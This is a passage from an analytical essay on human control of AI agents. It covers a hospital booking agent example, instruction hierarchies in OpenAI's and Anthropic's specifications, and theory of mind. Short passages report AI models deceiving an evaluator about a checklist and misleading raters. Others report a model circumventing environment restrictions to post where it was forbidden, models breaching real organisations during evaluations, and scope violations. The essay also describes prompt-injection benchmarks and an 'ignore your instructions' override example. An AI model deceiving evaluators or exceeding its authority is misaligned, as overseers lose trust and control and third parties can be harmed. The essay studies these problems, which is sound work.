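The robot also gains from being uncertain about the goal, because it then has a reason to ask. Suppose the booking agent could offer a patient a free slot with an unfamiliar doctor. The offer is worth 1 if the supervisor mainly wants slots filled and −1 if she mainly wants patients to keep their doctors. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking her takes time worth 0.1. At even odds, making the offer is worth 0 on average. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, because the agent will then make the offer only if she wants it. After the reversal, when the agent assigns a probability of 0.89 to her wanting patients to keep their doctors, asking is worth only about 0.01, and an agent certain of either aim would never ask.

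This makes accurate uncertainty useful for control, since an overconfident agent stops consulting people too early. But the theory assumes that the human knows her goal and that it stays fixed. The employers and applicants in the hiring scenario had not agreed on what "competence" means, so there was no settled θ to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculate the best pair of strategies by assuming that the two players can coordinate perfectly beforehand, and they acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow such a plan.

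### What did she believe when she acted?

The calculation for the booking agent assumed that the supervisor saw the situation correctly. Suppose there is an even chance that she wrongly believed the slot was double-booked. With that belief, she would probably reverse the change even if she only wanted to fill slots, say with probability 0.7. The overall probability of a reversal under that aim is now 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. If she wants patients to keep their doctors, assume it stays at 0.8 whatever she believed about the slot. The probability that this is her aim is then

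(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

The same click is now much weaker evidence of what she wants. It is also evidence of what she believed, since the chance that she thought the slot was double-booked rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. Asking her is now worth 0.33 − 0.1 = 0.23, compared with 0.01 before. An agent that ignores the possibility of a false belief will therefore be too sure of what she wants and see almost no reason to ask her.

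The agent can infer her intention better if it can find out what her screen showed. If the screen showed a double booking, the probability that she wants patients to keep their doctors is only 0.53, and the agent should tell her that the slot is free before it changes how it books. If the screen was correct, the probability returns to 0.89. The agent therefore needs some model of what she knows to infer her intention from her behaviour, and a record of what she has seen can be as important as one of her actions.

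Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of joint inference into a program. The program models a person as having preferences, beliefs, a level of random error, and possibly a tendency to give in to temptation. It observes someone walking around a small town to find a place to eat and calculates which combinations of these traits would explain the route. In one case, the walker takes a detour past the Noodle Shop, which is closed. The detour suggests a liking for noodles if the walker probably thought the shop was open. If the walker knew it was closed, the detour isn't evidence of a liking for noodles and may have been a way to avoid passing a tempting doughnut shop.

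The program can also infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. After seeing a person eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar routes, telling them that the walker had accurate beliefs. The explanations rated best were that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the program's reasoning resembles ordinary human judgement in simple cases, though people's judgements could be wrong too. An agent that discounts people's choices could also undermine their control over it. If the booking agent decided that the supervisor's reversals were lapses, it could use that to justify ignoring her corrections.

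False beliefs cause similar trouble when people rate an AI system's work. In 2017, developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand sometimes moved in front of the ball without touching it, and raters approved when they thought they saw a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests treating the approval as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. The system would then learn that people want the ball grasped, instead of learning to appear to grasp it.

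In this model, the true value of a course of events is the sum over its features of λ(ω)·*r*(ω), where λ(ω) is how far feature ω is present and *r*(ω) is how much the supervisor likes it. Her rating is the sum of ε(ω)·*r*(ω), where ε(ω) is how far she *believes* the feature is present. Recovering *r* from her ratings requires knowing ε. Suppose she rejects a booking because she wrongly thinks the patient has lost their usual doctor. An agent that used λ to interpret the rejection would learn to separate patients from their doctors, whereas one that used ε would learn to keep them together, as she wants.

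Even a perfect model of the supervisor's beliefs may not be enough. If the log omits the doctor's name and she always assumes that a filled slot keeps the patient with the usual doctor, her ratings show only how much she likes the combination, so the agent can't tell how she would feel about a filled slot with a stranger. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across the cases she sees vary enough to cover, in a precise mathematical sense, the combinations of features that can really occur. Showing the doctor's name in the log would help here, because the agent can learn more about the supervisor when she knows more about the agent.

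### Does behaviour settle what people want?

Each of these methods assumes something about how people get from goals to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a system could learn this from behaviour along with the goals. They represent a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is her reward function and *p*, the "planner", turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each state. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her policy perfectly still has to find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π.

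Any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed behaviour. The supervisor who keeps reversing changes of doctor may value continuity of care and act sensibly, or she may want to fill slots and do it very badly. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because both explanations fit everything she would ever do. If the agent makes no assumptions about her planner, then whatever it does, there is a reward function she might have under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

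Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this leads to the wrong answer if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Two descriptions add almost nothing to the length of a description of the behaviour itself. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to follow policy π. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and succeeds perfectly. Any sensible description, with planner *p* and reward function *R*, also has a counterpart of nearly the same length. If −*p* is the planner that does for each reward function what *p* would do for its opposite, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). So a person who hates continuity of care and always acts against her own wishes behaves just like one who loves it and acts sensibly.

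One objection is that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists also split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the initial conditions, and they could choose an implausible split, such as a trivial law with the whole history of the universe written into the initial conditions. But a physicist can do a lot with any split that makes the right predictions, while an agent that has to help someone needs the right split, because a person's goal and its opposite call for opposite actions.

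The more vulnerable step is the claim that a sensible description of a person is much longer than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. They point out that a full description would have to specify every bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image remains, so the agent still could not use simplicity alone to determine whether the supervisor loves continuity of care or hates it.

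Another reply is that people work out each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a small set into AI systems. The program by Evans and colleagues already has some built in, since it allows for only a few kinds of error and excludes the possibility that a person always does the opposite of what they want. Such assumptions can be wrong for a particular person or culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

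The agent could also ask the supervisor what she wants. Her answer is still behaviour that the agent has to interpret, so it must assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. These assumptions are fairly safe when the agent is moving appointments, but much less safe when it helps people decide about matters they have never thought through. People's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, and in such cases the agent's own questions may shape the answers.

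Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues agree that IRL is probably not enough to learn people's preferences, but think it could still help keep an AI agent's representations in line with people's reasons, provided that designers check the agent's assumptions about people against evidence. That seems right for most uses discussed here. The result means that somebody has to choose the assumptions an agent starts from, not that the agent can't learn what a supervisor wants. For meaningful human control, it should be possible to find out who chose those assumptions and why.

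### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model normally has no explicit list of goals with a probability for each. Much of what it represents about people comes from training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve of. This training can teach a model much about what people will approve of without teaching it what they want. Because it relies on people's judgments, the problem of false beliefs arises here too. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed it had completed a checklist. They also cite research in which similar models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

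Lang and Forré suggest that language models could also help solve this problem. Nobody can list all the features a person uses to judge an AI system's work, but a large model's internal representations may already contain those features, or others that can be translated into them. Developers might use these representations to estimate what a rater believed. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so it does not show that current models represent people's beliefs accurately enough to make such estimates.

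Baum and colleagues rely more on deciding in advance when an agent must consult someone. Their agenda can require the agent to stop when its uncertainty passes a threshold, when a case is new, when the stakes are high, or when its actions as a whole drift from a stated purpose. The uncertainty threshold works only if the agent's uncertainty is accurate, and the booking example shows how an agent that overlooks a false belief can be confident for bad reasons. The triggers for new cases and high stakes are useful partly because they don't depend on the agent's confidence about what the supervisor wants.

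A hospital could test its agent by changing one thing at a time, which is also how the tracking condition defines responsiveness to reasons.

| What the testers change | What they keep the same | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose given in earlier messages: shorter waits for everyone, or a full day for a visiting specialist | The order "leave no gaps" | Offers the slots to different patients |
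| Whether the supervisor's screen wrongly shows a double booking | Her reversal of the change | Corrects the mistake before changing how it books |
| Whether earlier messages settle which aim matters more | The order and the stakes | Asks only when they don't |

The testers should look at what the agent does, because it could describe the supervisor's beliefs correctly when questioned and still ignore them when making bookings. Success would not necessarily show that the agent has a theory of mind. The testers should also count both the unnecessary questions the agent asks and the necessary ones it fails to ask. Many of the coding-agent users surveyed for *Hedwig* wanted few check-ins, and a supervisor who gets forty questions a day may start approving them without reading them.

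## How can an AI system represent who has authority over it?

*Authority* is the right to direct the system or permit an action. It comes from roles and rules, so an agent can't work it out from what people want or are able to do. Suppose a consultant at the hospital asks the booking agent to move one of her patients into her Friday clinic. Her request is clear, she knows the patient well, and her login lets her message the agent. But if the department has given only the supervisor the right to direct bookings, the agent shouldn't act on her request without checking.

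Authority can also change while everything else stays the same. When the supervisor goes on leave, her deputy takes over. She still wants the same things and her password still works, so an agent that had inferred her goals perfectly would have no reason to notice the change. Being able to do something also doesn't show that a person has the authority to do it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use for nails.

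An agent can infer authority from evidence such as job titles, the staff rota or the department's written procedures. Custom is harder to interpret. If consultants have moved their own patients for years and the supervisor has never objected, the department may have tacitly permitted it, or she may have been too busy to complain. Somebody with the right to decide has to say whether the practice was permitted.

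### What the agent has to represent

| What the agent must represent | An entry for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Who may instruct it | The supervisor, or her deputy when she is on leave |
| On what | Moves within the department; a consultant may close her own clinic but not a colleague's |
| Until when | The deputy's authority ends at eight on Monday morning |
| Who prevails in a conflict | Hospital policy over the supervisor, and the supervisor over the consultants |
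| When to ask | Before any cancellation, and whenever the sender's role is unclear |

The time limit is easy to overlook. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a framework for testing how language models handle instructions, treats authorisation as specific to an action and a time, so the newest instruction doesn't automatically take priority. Suppose the deputy tells the agent on Sunday to hold ten slots for a visiting specialist, and on Monday afternoon asks it to hold ten more. By then she no longer has the authority to make the second request, but her Sunday order stands until the supervisor withdraws it.

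Somebody must also have the right to change the entries. Research on automated driving separates the authority to control a vehicle from the authority to change who controls it. In one European project, the driver could shift control toward herself or the automation, while in ordinary driving the automation could usually only propose a shift. The booking agent could likewise suggest that it be allowed to cancel appointments without asking, but it must not grant itself that permission or accept it from a consultant.

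Whether an agent should ask about a sender's authority depends on the probability *q* that the sender has it, the harm *h* of acting without it and the burden *c* of asking. If asking reliably reveals the answer, it is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)·*h* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 50 for a wrongful cancellation, the agent should ask whenever there is more than a 2% chance that the sender lacks authority. For a move that staff can easily reverse, with *h* = 2, the threshold is 50%. This calculation applies only when the agent is unsure about a limit. If it knows that an action is forbidden, it doesn't have permission to act, whatever the result of the calculation.

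### Ability, authority and responsibility

The same research on driving offers a rule for dividing control between people and machines: ability should not be smaller than authority, and authority should not be smaller than responsibility. If each is a share of control, the rule is

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Ability here includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. If the hospital holds the supervisor responsible for waiting times but only the vendor may change how long the agent waits for a reply, her responsibility exceeds her authority. If she has the right to stop any text message but the agent sends four hundred a minute, her authority exceeds her ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property likewise requires that the responsibility of the people in charge be in proportion to their ability and authority.

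Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In the European project, the automation could take over in an emergency that was too fast for the driver, yet the driver kept the right to override it. The designers accepted this inconsistency because the law required this right.

An AI agent can satisfy the rule and still be dangerous, because the rule puts no upper limit on ability. For example, a hospital's booking agent has more ability than authority if its login can change every department's calendar but it has permission to change only one. The hospital then depends on the agent to represent that limit correctly and stay within it. Restricting the login to the permitted calendar protects the others, however the agent represents its authority over them.

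### How OpenAI ranks instructions

An agent built on a language model receives everything as text: the vendor's settings, the supervisor's orders, a patient's reply, a web page. Its developers therefore have to teach it which text counts as an order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave, gives every instruction one of these ranks, from highest to lowest:

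1. Root: fixed rules from OpenAI that no message can override.
2. System: rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or the user's age, for example.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context can override, such as not swearing.
6. No authority: quoted text, files, the results of tools and the model's own earlier messages.

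These ranks come from the October 2025 edition. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, links to a newer edition from December. In its more recent explanation of its approach, OpenAI still gives each policy and instruction an authority level.

The model should first collect every instruction that might apply and give each the rank of its source. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranking instruction, any that a later message of the same rank replaces, and any that look like mistakes. A lower-ranking source can't override a higher-ranking instruction by arguing against it. For example, if a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, the chatbot should refuse.

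The application attaches the rank to each message, and the model can't write the label itself, so nobody can gain a higher rank just by claiming one. But the label identifies a channel, which several people may share. If the supervisor and the consultant both write to the booking agent as users, they have equal rank, and the consultant's later message replaces the supervisor's earlier one. To prevent this, the hospital has to describe its chain of authority in the developer's instructions and give the agent a reliable way to tell who is writing.

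People can also delegate authority to text that has none by default. A programmer who asks for a new feature usually wants the model to follow the instructions in the project's files. The model then has to judge how far that authority extends. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop lets customers' saved preferences affect the style of a reply but not its substance. One customer uses these preferences to tell the assistant to say thank you and to grant any shipping discount. The assistant should say thank you but refuse free shipping.

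For longer tasks, OpenAI requires an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope defines which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. It also sets a time after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The agent must pass these limits, and any later changes such as an order to stop, on to any other agents it uses. It may not exceed the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, though it can ask for a wider one.

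OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### How Anthropic ranks principals

Anthropic takes a less mechanical approach with its Claude models. The current *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, ranks *principals*, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, followed by operators, who build products with Claude, and then users. A party's role in the conversation determines its rank, so an Anthropic employee who sets up an application counts as an operator.

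Anthropic distinguishes between Claude's principals, whose instructions it follows, and other people whose interests it should consider. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not take instructions from them. A patient would be in a similar position with the booking agent. The agent should care whether he gets an appointment he can attend, but he has no authority to make it move another patient's appointment.

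The ranking is explicitly not a strict hierarchy. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Operators can also give users more permissions, but no more than operators themselves have. If Claude directs copies of itself, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats what they send back as information, not as instructions.

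Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic tells it to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company. It should be less suspicious when such a message asks for more caution, because it would often accept that request from an ordinary user. Claude should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause even if it disagrees, partly because doing nothing is rarely harmful. In a hospital, though, stopping can do harm. If the booking agent stopped texting patients because a stranger told it to, people might travel to clinics that weren't taking place.

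OpenAI's procedure should make it easier for an overseer to predict which instruction takes priority. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but it generally prefers judgement because rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. Both companies use rules and judgement. A hospital would probably want fixed rules for cancellations and more judgement for the wording of texts.

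Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the ranking among Anthropic's more specific guidelines is unclear. He also notes that the company's interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. Anthropic justifies its higher rank by its responsibility for Claude, which fits the rule that authority should not be smaller than responsibility. That argument supports giving the company enough authority to answer for the model, but it doesn't justify putting the company's commercial interests first. Without a clear ranking of the guidelines, overseers can't predict how Claude will resolve a conflict between two of them.

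### Permissions outside the model

A limit can also hold without the model representing it. The hospital could set its booking system to reject any cancellation without the supervisor's approval. The appointment would then stand even if the agent wrongly believed that a consultant could approve cancellations. OpenAI recommends recording an agent's scope in a structured form that lists the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can check and enforce it.

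Software can enforce only the limits someone can state precisely. It can check that a text message goes to a patient of the department, but it will have trouble checking that the message serves the purpose for which the supervisor allowed texting. Very narrow limits also make the system ask too many questions again, and OpenAI warns that users may learn to confirm everything automatically.

The agent still needs to understand the limits that software enforces. Otherwise it may treat a refused cancellation as a technical fault and look for another way to free the slot, such as moving the patient to a date years away. The system should therefore tell the agent that it lacks permission and whom to ask, instead of returning only an error message.

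### Do current models follow the ranking?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, tested this with 2,688 scenarios. Of these, 2,323 contained a conflict, and the rest checked that models could do the ordinary task. In one set of conflicts, a user asks for something forbidden by the system prompt, which contains an application's standing instructions. Some requests are direct and others subtle, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the model must not use the word "example". In the other set, a user sets a harmless task and the conflicting instruction is hidden in what a tool returns, such as an email.

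Across 32 model configurations, each run five times, overall compliance with the higher-ranking instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Compliance averaged 84.6% when the system prompt conflicted with the user's instructions and 69.6% when the user's instructions conflicted with a tool's output. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second.

In conflicts between the system prompt and the user, models did worst on restrictions about which tools they could call, and those restrictions largely determine what an agent can do. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or facts of their answer. One possible explanation, which the scores alone can't confirm, is that users normally have the right to ask for a tool, whereas an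 email that demands a purchase looks suspicious.

McCauley and colleagues also added warnings about untrusted tool output to some system prompts. The warnings helped some models, and their effect depended partly on how the conflicting instruction arrived. A model that improves after a warning may have lacked the information that tool output has no authority, or it may have had that information but not used it until the warning drew attention to it.

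These scenarios leave out some of what the booking agent needs. Each has only one user message, so nobody's authority expires and no deputy takes over. In the conflicts, tool output also never has delegated authority, so a model could do well by ignoring every instruction in it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* points out that ignoring them all would not be robust instruction following, since a lower-ranking instruction may serve the user's task.

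### Representing a limit and respecting it

An agent that exceeds its authority may have misunderstood its limits, or it may have represented them correctly and acted against them. It may also have followed the limits its overseers gave it, which they had described incorrectly. Its behaviour can look the same in all three cases.

Looking inside the model might help to tell them apart. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a test of eight models given contradictory instructions, one from the system prompt and one from the user, about matters such as format and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, usually followed the user. The researchers could predict which instruction it would follow from the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. By shifting those numbers in a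 particular direction, they raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530.

The signal in this experiment predicts which instruction the model will follow. A model could contain that signal without representing who has the right to decide, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represented the system prompt as having priority and disobeyed it. A signal that still correctly identified the higher-ranking source when the model followed the other one would be evidence of disregard. The steering result also comes from only one model and four conflicts, none about safety.

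Incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* describes a case that OpenAI reported in 2026. A model working on a long task had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it found an instruction in a public code repository to submit results there. After about an hour, it found a way past the restrictions on its environment and submitted its results to the repository.

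The order to use only Slack was clear, so it seems unlikely that the model was misinformed about where to post. It may have represented authority wrongly, treating the repository's instruction as binding. The hour of effort suggests that it registered an obstacle, but it could have taken the obstacle for a fault rather than a prohibition. Alternatively, it may have represented the prohibition and gone ahead anyway. The sequence of events fits either account, so the paper recommends recording separately what the agent did, whether it had authorisation, how long the competing instruction was in view and whether any tool had failed.

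Misinformation may better explain a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. If testers wrongly tell a model that everything it can reach belongs to the exercise, the model may attack a real company while representing its permission exactly as the testers gave it. But a model that came across signs that its target was real should have stopped and asked. If it carried on, it may have misunderstood how far its permission went, or understood the limit and ignored it.

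In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The cause is unclear from this description. If the violations occurred mainly where the scope was vague, that would suggest the model had represented its scope incorrectly. It would seem instead to have disregarded its limits if they were plainly stated and it could repeat them when asked. If the testers had described the scope wrongly, some of the apparent violations would be their mistake. OpenAI had good reason to delay the release without settling this, since users would face the same unauthorised actions whatever the cause.

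The right repair does depend on the cause. A hospital whose booking agent cancelled a clinic without permission could repeat the one-change-at-a-time test on a copy of the booking system. If correcting a wrong entry in the rota prevents the cancellation, the hospital misinformed the agent and should fix its records. If the rota was right and the agent stops cancelling once its instructions explain that consultants can't approve cancellations, it had probably misunderstood who was in charge. If it can state the rule correctly and still cancels, more explanation is unlikely to help, and the hospital should remove its ability to cancel clinics.

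## Does human control require the AI to have a model of people?

A hospital that restricts its booking agent's login to one calendar doesn't need the agent to represent that limit. If designers could use similar restrictions in place of everything else the agent needs to know about people, control would require people to understand the AI but would not require the AI to understand people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that control requires both, but the theory of tracking they started from leaves this uncertain.

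### Tracking without a model

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Nozick required a belief to vary with the facts, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. Suppose a viewer sees Federer about to win Wimbledon, switches off the television and concludes that he is the champion. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer does win this year's final too, so the viewer's belief is true, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

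A thermometer tracks temperature without any model of the room, so a system might likewise track people's reasons without a model of any person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't draw this conclusion themselves. They do expect a system to represent changes in the facts, so a weapon would have to register that children were present at the target, but their definition doesn't require it to represent the commander.

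The reasons also don't have to come from the system's user. On their account, a self-driving car should obey all the traffic rules set by the public authority and some unwritten driving conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's unusual interpretation of them. Engineers can build in the legislators' reasons before the car leaves the factory, and the car needn't know anything about the driver.

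Designers can also change an AI's surroundings. Separate lanes keep cyclists away from automated cars, so the cars don't have to represent what cyclists intend. The hospital could do something similar for patients who are slow to answer texts. If staff fill a third of each clinic's slots by telephone, the agent can keep giving the rest to whoever replies first. Waiting times become fairer, although the agent still doesn't represent the supervisor's wish for fairness.

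Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, makes a comparable argument about weapons. Commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures would use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, so nobody would have to supervise the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that current procedures are enough for every future weapon. In all these cases, people do the representing beforehand, when they write the rules, build the lanes or choose the mission.

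### When the reasons change during operation

People can only prepare for reasons they foresee, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the relevant reasons to change over time and between contexts. Reasons also differ between people. In hiring, the employer may want more applicants while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves. In automated driving, the goals of safety, shorter journeys and independence for older passengers can conflict.

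A machine with a fixed design can't keep up with changes in a person's reasons unless something it senses or stores depends on those reasons. The machine's action *a* depends on what it senses, *e*, and what it has stored, *m*, so *a* = *g*(*e*, *m*). Suppose the person's reason changes from *r* to *r*′, and the right action changes with it. If *e* and *m* are the same in both cases, *a* will be the same too, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

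A system could respond to human reasons through something as simple as a dial. A hospital's medicine fridge has a temperature sensor and a dial, and the reason for keeping medicines cold is the same for every nurse on every shift. If the pharmacist starts stocking a drug that needs colder storage, she turns the dial. The fridge's behaviour then varies with her reason, because she is part of the system that has to respond. The dial setting represents one thing she wants, but calling it a model of her would be a stretch. The designers reduced everything that matters about people to one number, which a person updates.

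Nobody could provide a setting for every reason that should affect how the booking agent schedules appointments. One week the supervisor wants a lighter clinic for a doctor returning from illness, and the next week a transport strike makes early appointments useless to patients from out of town. She may mention one of these in an email and reveal the other only by reversing a few bookings. To respond, the agent has to estimate from this evidence what she wants, including in cases she has never mentioned. This estimate is a model of her intentions, whatever form it takes in the software.

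Human control therefore does not require the AI to have a model of people when designers can list the reasons that will matter and give someone a workable control for each one that may change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are right that it does when the list has no natural end, or when the reasons change faster than people can adjust the controls. The fridge is an example of the first case and an open-ended agent of the second. A hospital can move its agent towards the first case by limiting it to one task, such as giving patients from a cancelled clinic the next free slots in order of urgency. The supervisor could also supply the missing information herself by approving every booking, but then the agent would save her little work.

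### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

An agent that does need a model of its overseers may have to represent either what moves them to act or what they have good reason to do. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that the tracking condition could refer to either. A *motivating reason* is the reason someone acts on, which many philosophers describe as a belief paired with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. People can make such mistakes about a single action or a whole career, so proximal and distal reasons can each be motivating or normative.

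Earlier attempts to turn tracking into engineering requirements mostly used motivating reasons, such as a driver's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that they should have used normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. A drug addict's craving and her belief that the drug will satisfy it give her strong motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. Accounts of responsibility use normative reasons to explain such cases, and he thinks the theory of tracking should do the same because it gets much of its plausibility from those accounts. Some philosophers reply that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. But several of them mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so a system that tracked her actual intentions would still track the wrong thing.

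Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples support two readings of the tracking condition. They describe a change in the commander's reasons as a change in a fact, namely who is at the target. But they also say that a crude weapon used in an unlawful attack satisfies the tracking condition because it serves the commander's bad reasons. If tracking concerns normative reasons, that weapon probably fails the condition, and blaming the commander has to rest on tracing. Veluwenkamp could accept this, since he prefers a version of the theory where tracing alone settles who is responsible. If preventing suffering is a reason for everyone, a system's response to that reason doesn't show who controls the system.

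The two readings require the booking agent to model different things. Suppose the supervisor wants a free slot left alone because she wrongly believes it is double-booked. An agent that tracks her motivating reasons needs an accurate model of her beliefs and wishes, and it will leave the slot empty. An agent that tracks normative reasons also needs to know whether the slot is free and which patient needs it most.

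The normative reading still requires a model of people, because many of the facts that count are about people, such as a patient's fear of a particular doctor or a decision by someone with authority. This reading also risks letting an agent override everyone based on its own opinion of what really counts. But an agent can be required to respond to good reasons without being trusted to judge them alone. In the double-booking case, it should tell the supervisor that the slot is free and let her decide. To do so, it has to represent both that fact and her mistaken belief.

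### What counts as having a model of a person?

Some agents have an explicit model of the user as a separate component. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes an agent that uses an internal simulator to predict the user's response to each proposed action before it acts. It cites chess studies in which people did better with an AI partner adjusted to their skill than with a stronger, unadjusted one. *DPMT* (2025) tested an agent with an explicit model of its partner in a cooperative game, and the agent had the best scores with human players on all three maps. However, the players followed fixed strategies, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could adapt to someone who changed strategy.

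Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, sets a stricter standard. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use them to predict and explain behaviour. Cuzzolin defines the machine version as the problem of continually learning a mapping

*f*: 2^𝒜 → ℳ, where each model *m* in ℳ is itself a mapping *m*: ℰ → 𝒪.

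Here 𝒜 is the set of possible agents, 2^𝒜 the set of all classes of them, and ℳ the set of possible models. A model *m* turns a situation from ℰ into "insights" from 𝒪, such as what the person intends or will do next. A booking agent with a fixed profile of its supervisor would have one *m* but no *f*, so it could not form a model of her deputy. Cuzzolin also expects the system to seek evidence when it is unsure and to handle beliefs about beliefs. He finds that existing approaches only partly meet these requirements. Control doesn't seem to need this much in a small department, where staff could write and revise a profile for each supervisor.

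An agent without a separate user model may still carry information about the user in its neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who gave two small language models stories in which a character has a false belief. They trained probes, which are simple programs for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could read the character's belief separately from the true state of the world. But the signal for the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while the signal for the true state was fairly stable. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it acts.

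A third standard is purely behavioural. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They argue that adapting doesn't require an explicit model of the partner. In their experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. "Regret" is how far a player's average reward per round fell short of the best possible, and random play has a regret of about 1.

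| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program using a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 |

Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played little better than chance. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. The simple program adapted well, although few people would say it has a theory of mind. The models are old and the opponent was very simple, but the gap between predicting and acting matters for control because a supervisor gains nothing from an agent that represents her wishes correctly but doesn't act on them.

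Behaviour is the closest of the three standards to tracking, which concerns what a system does when the reasons differ. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system should be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. Testers can try only some of the possible cases, so an explicit model that overseers can read and correct is useful, provided the agent acts on it.

### Do language models have a theory of mind?

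In a standard false-belief test, someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, and the test-taker says where the character will look for it. *ToMBench* (2024) recounts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so well on such tests in 2023 that some researchers thought theory of mind might have "spontaneously emerged" in them. Others suspected a "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues.

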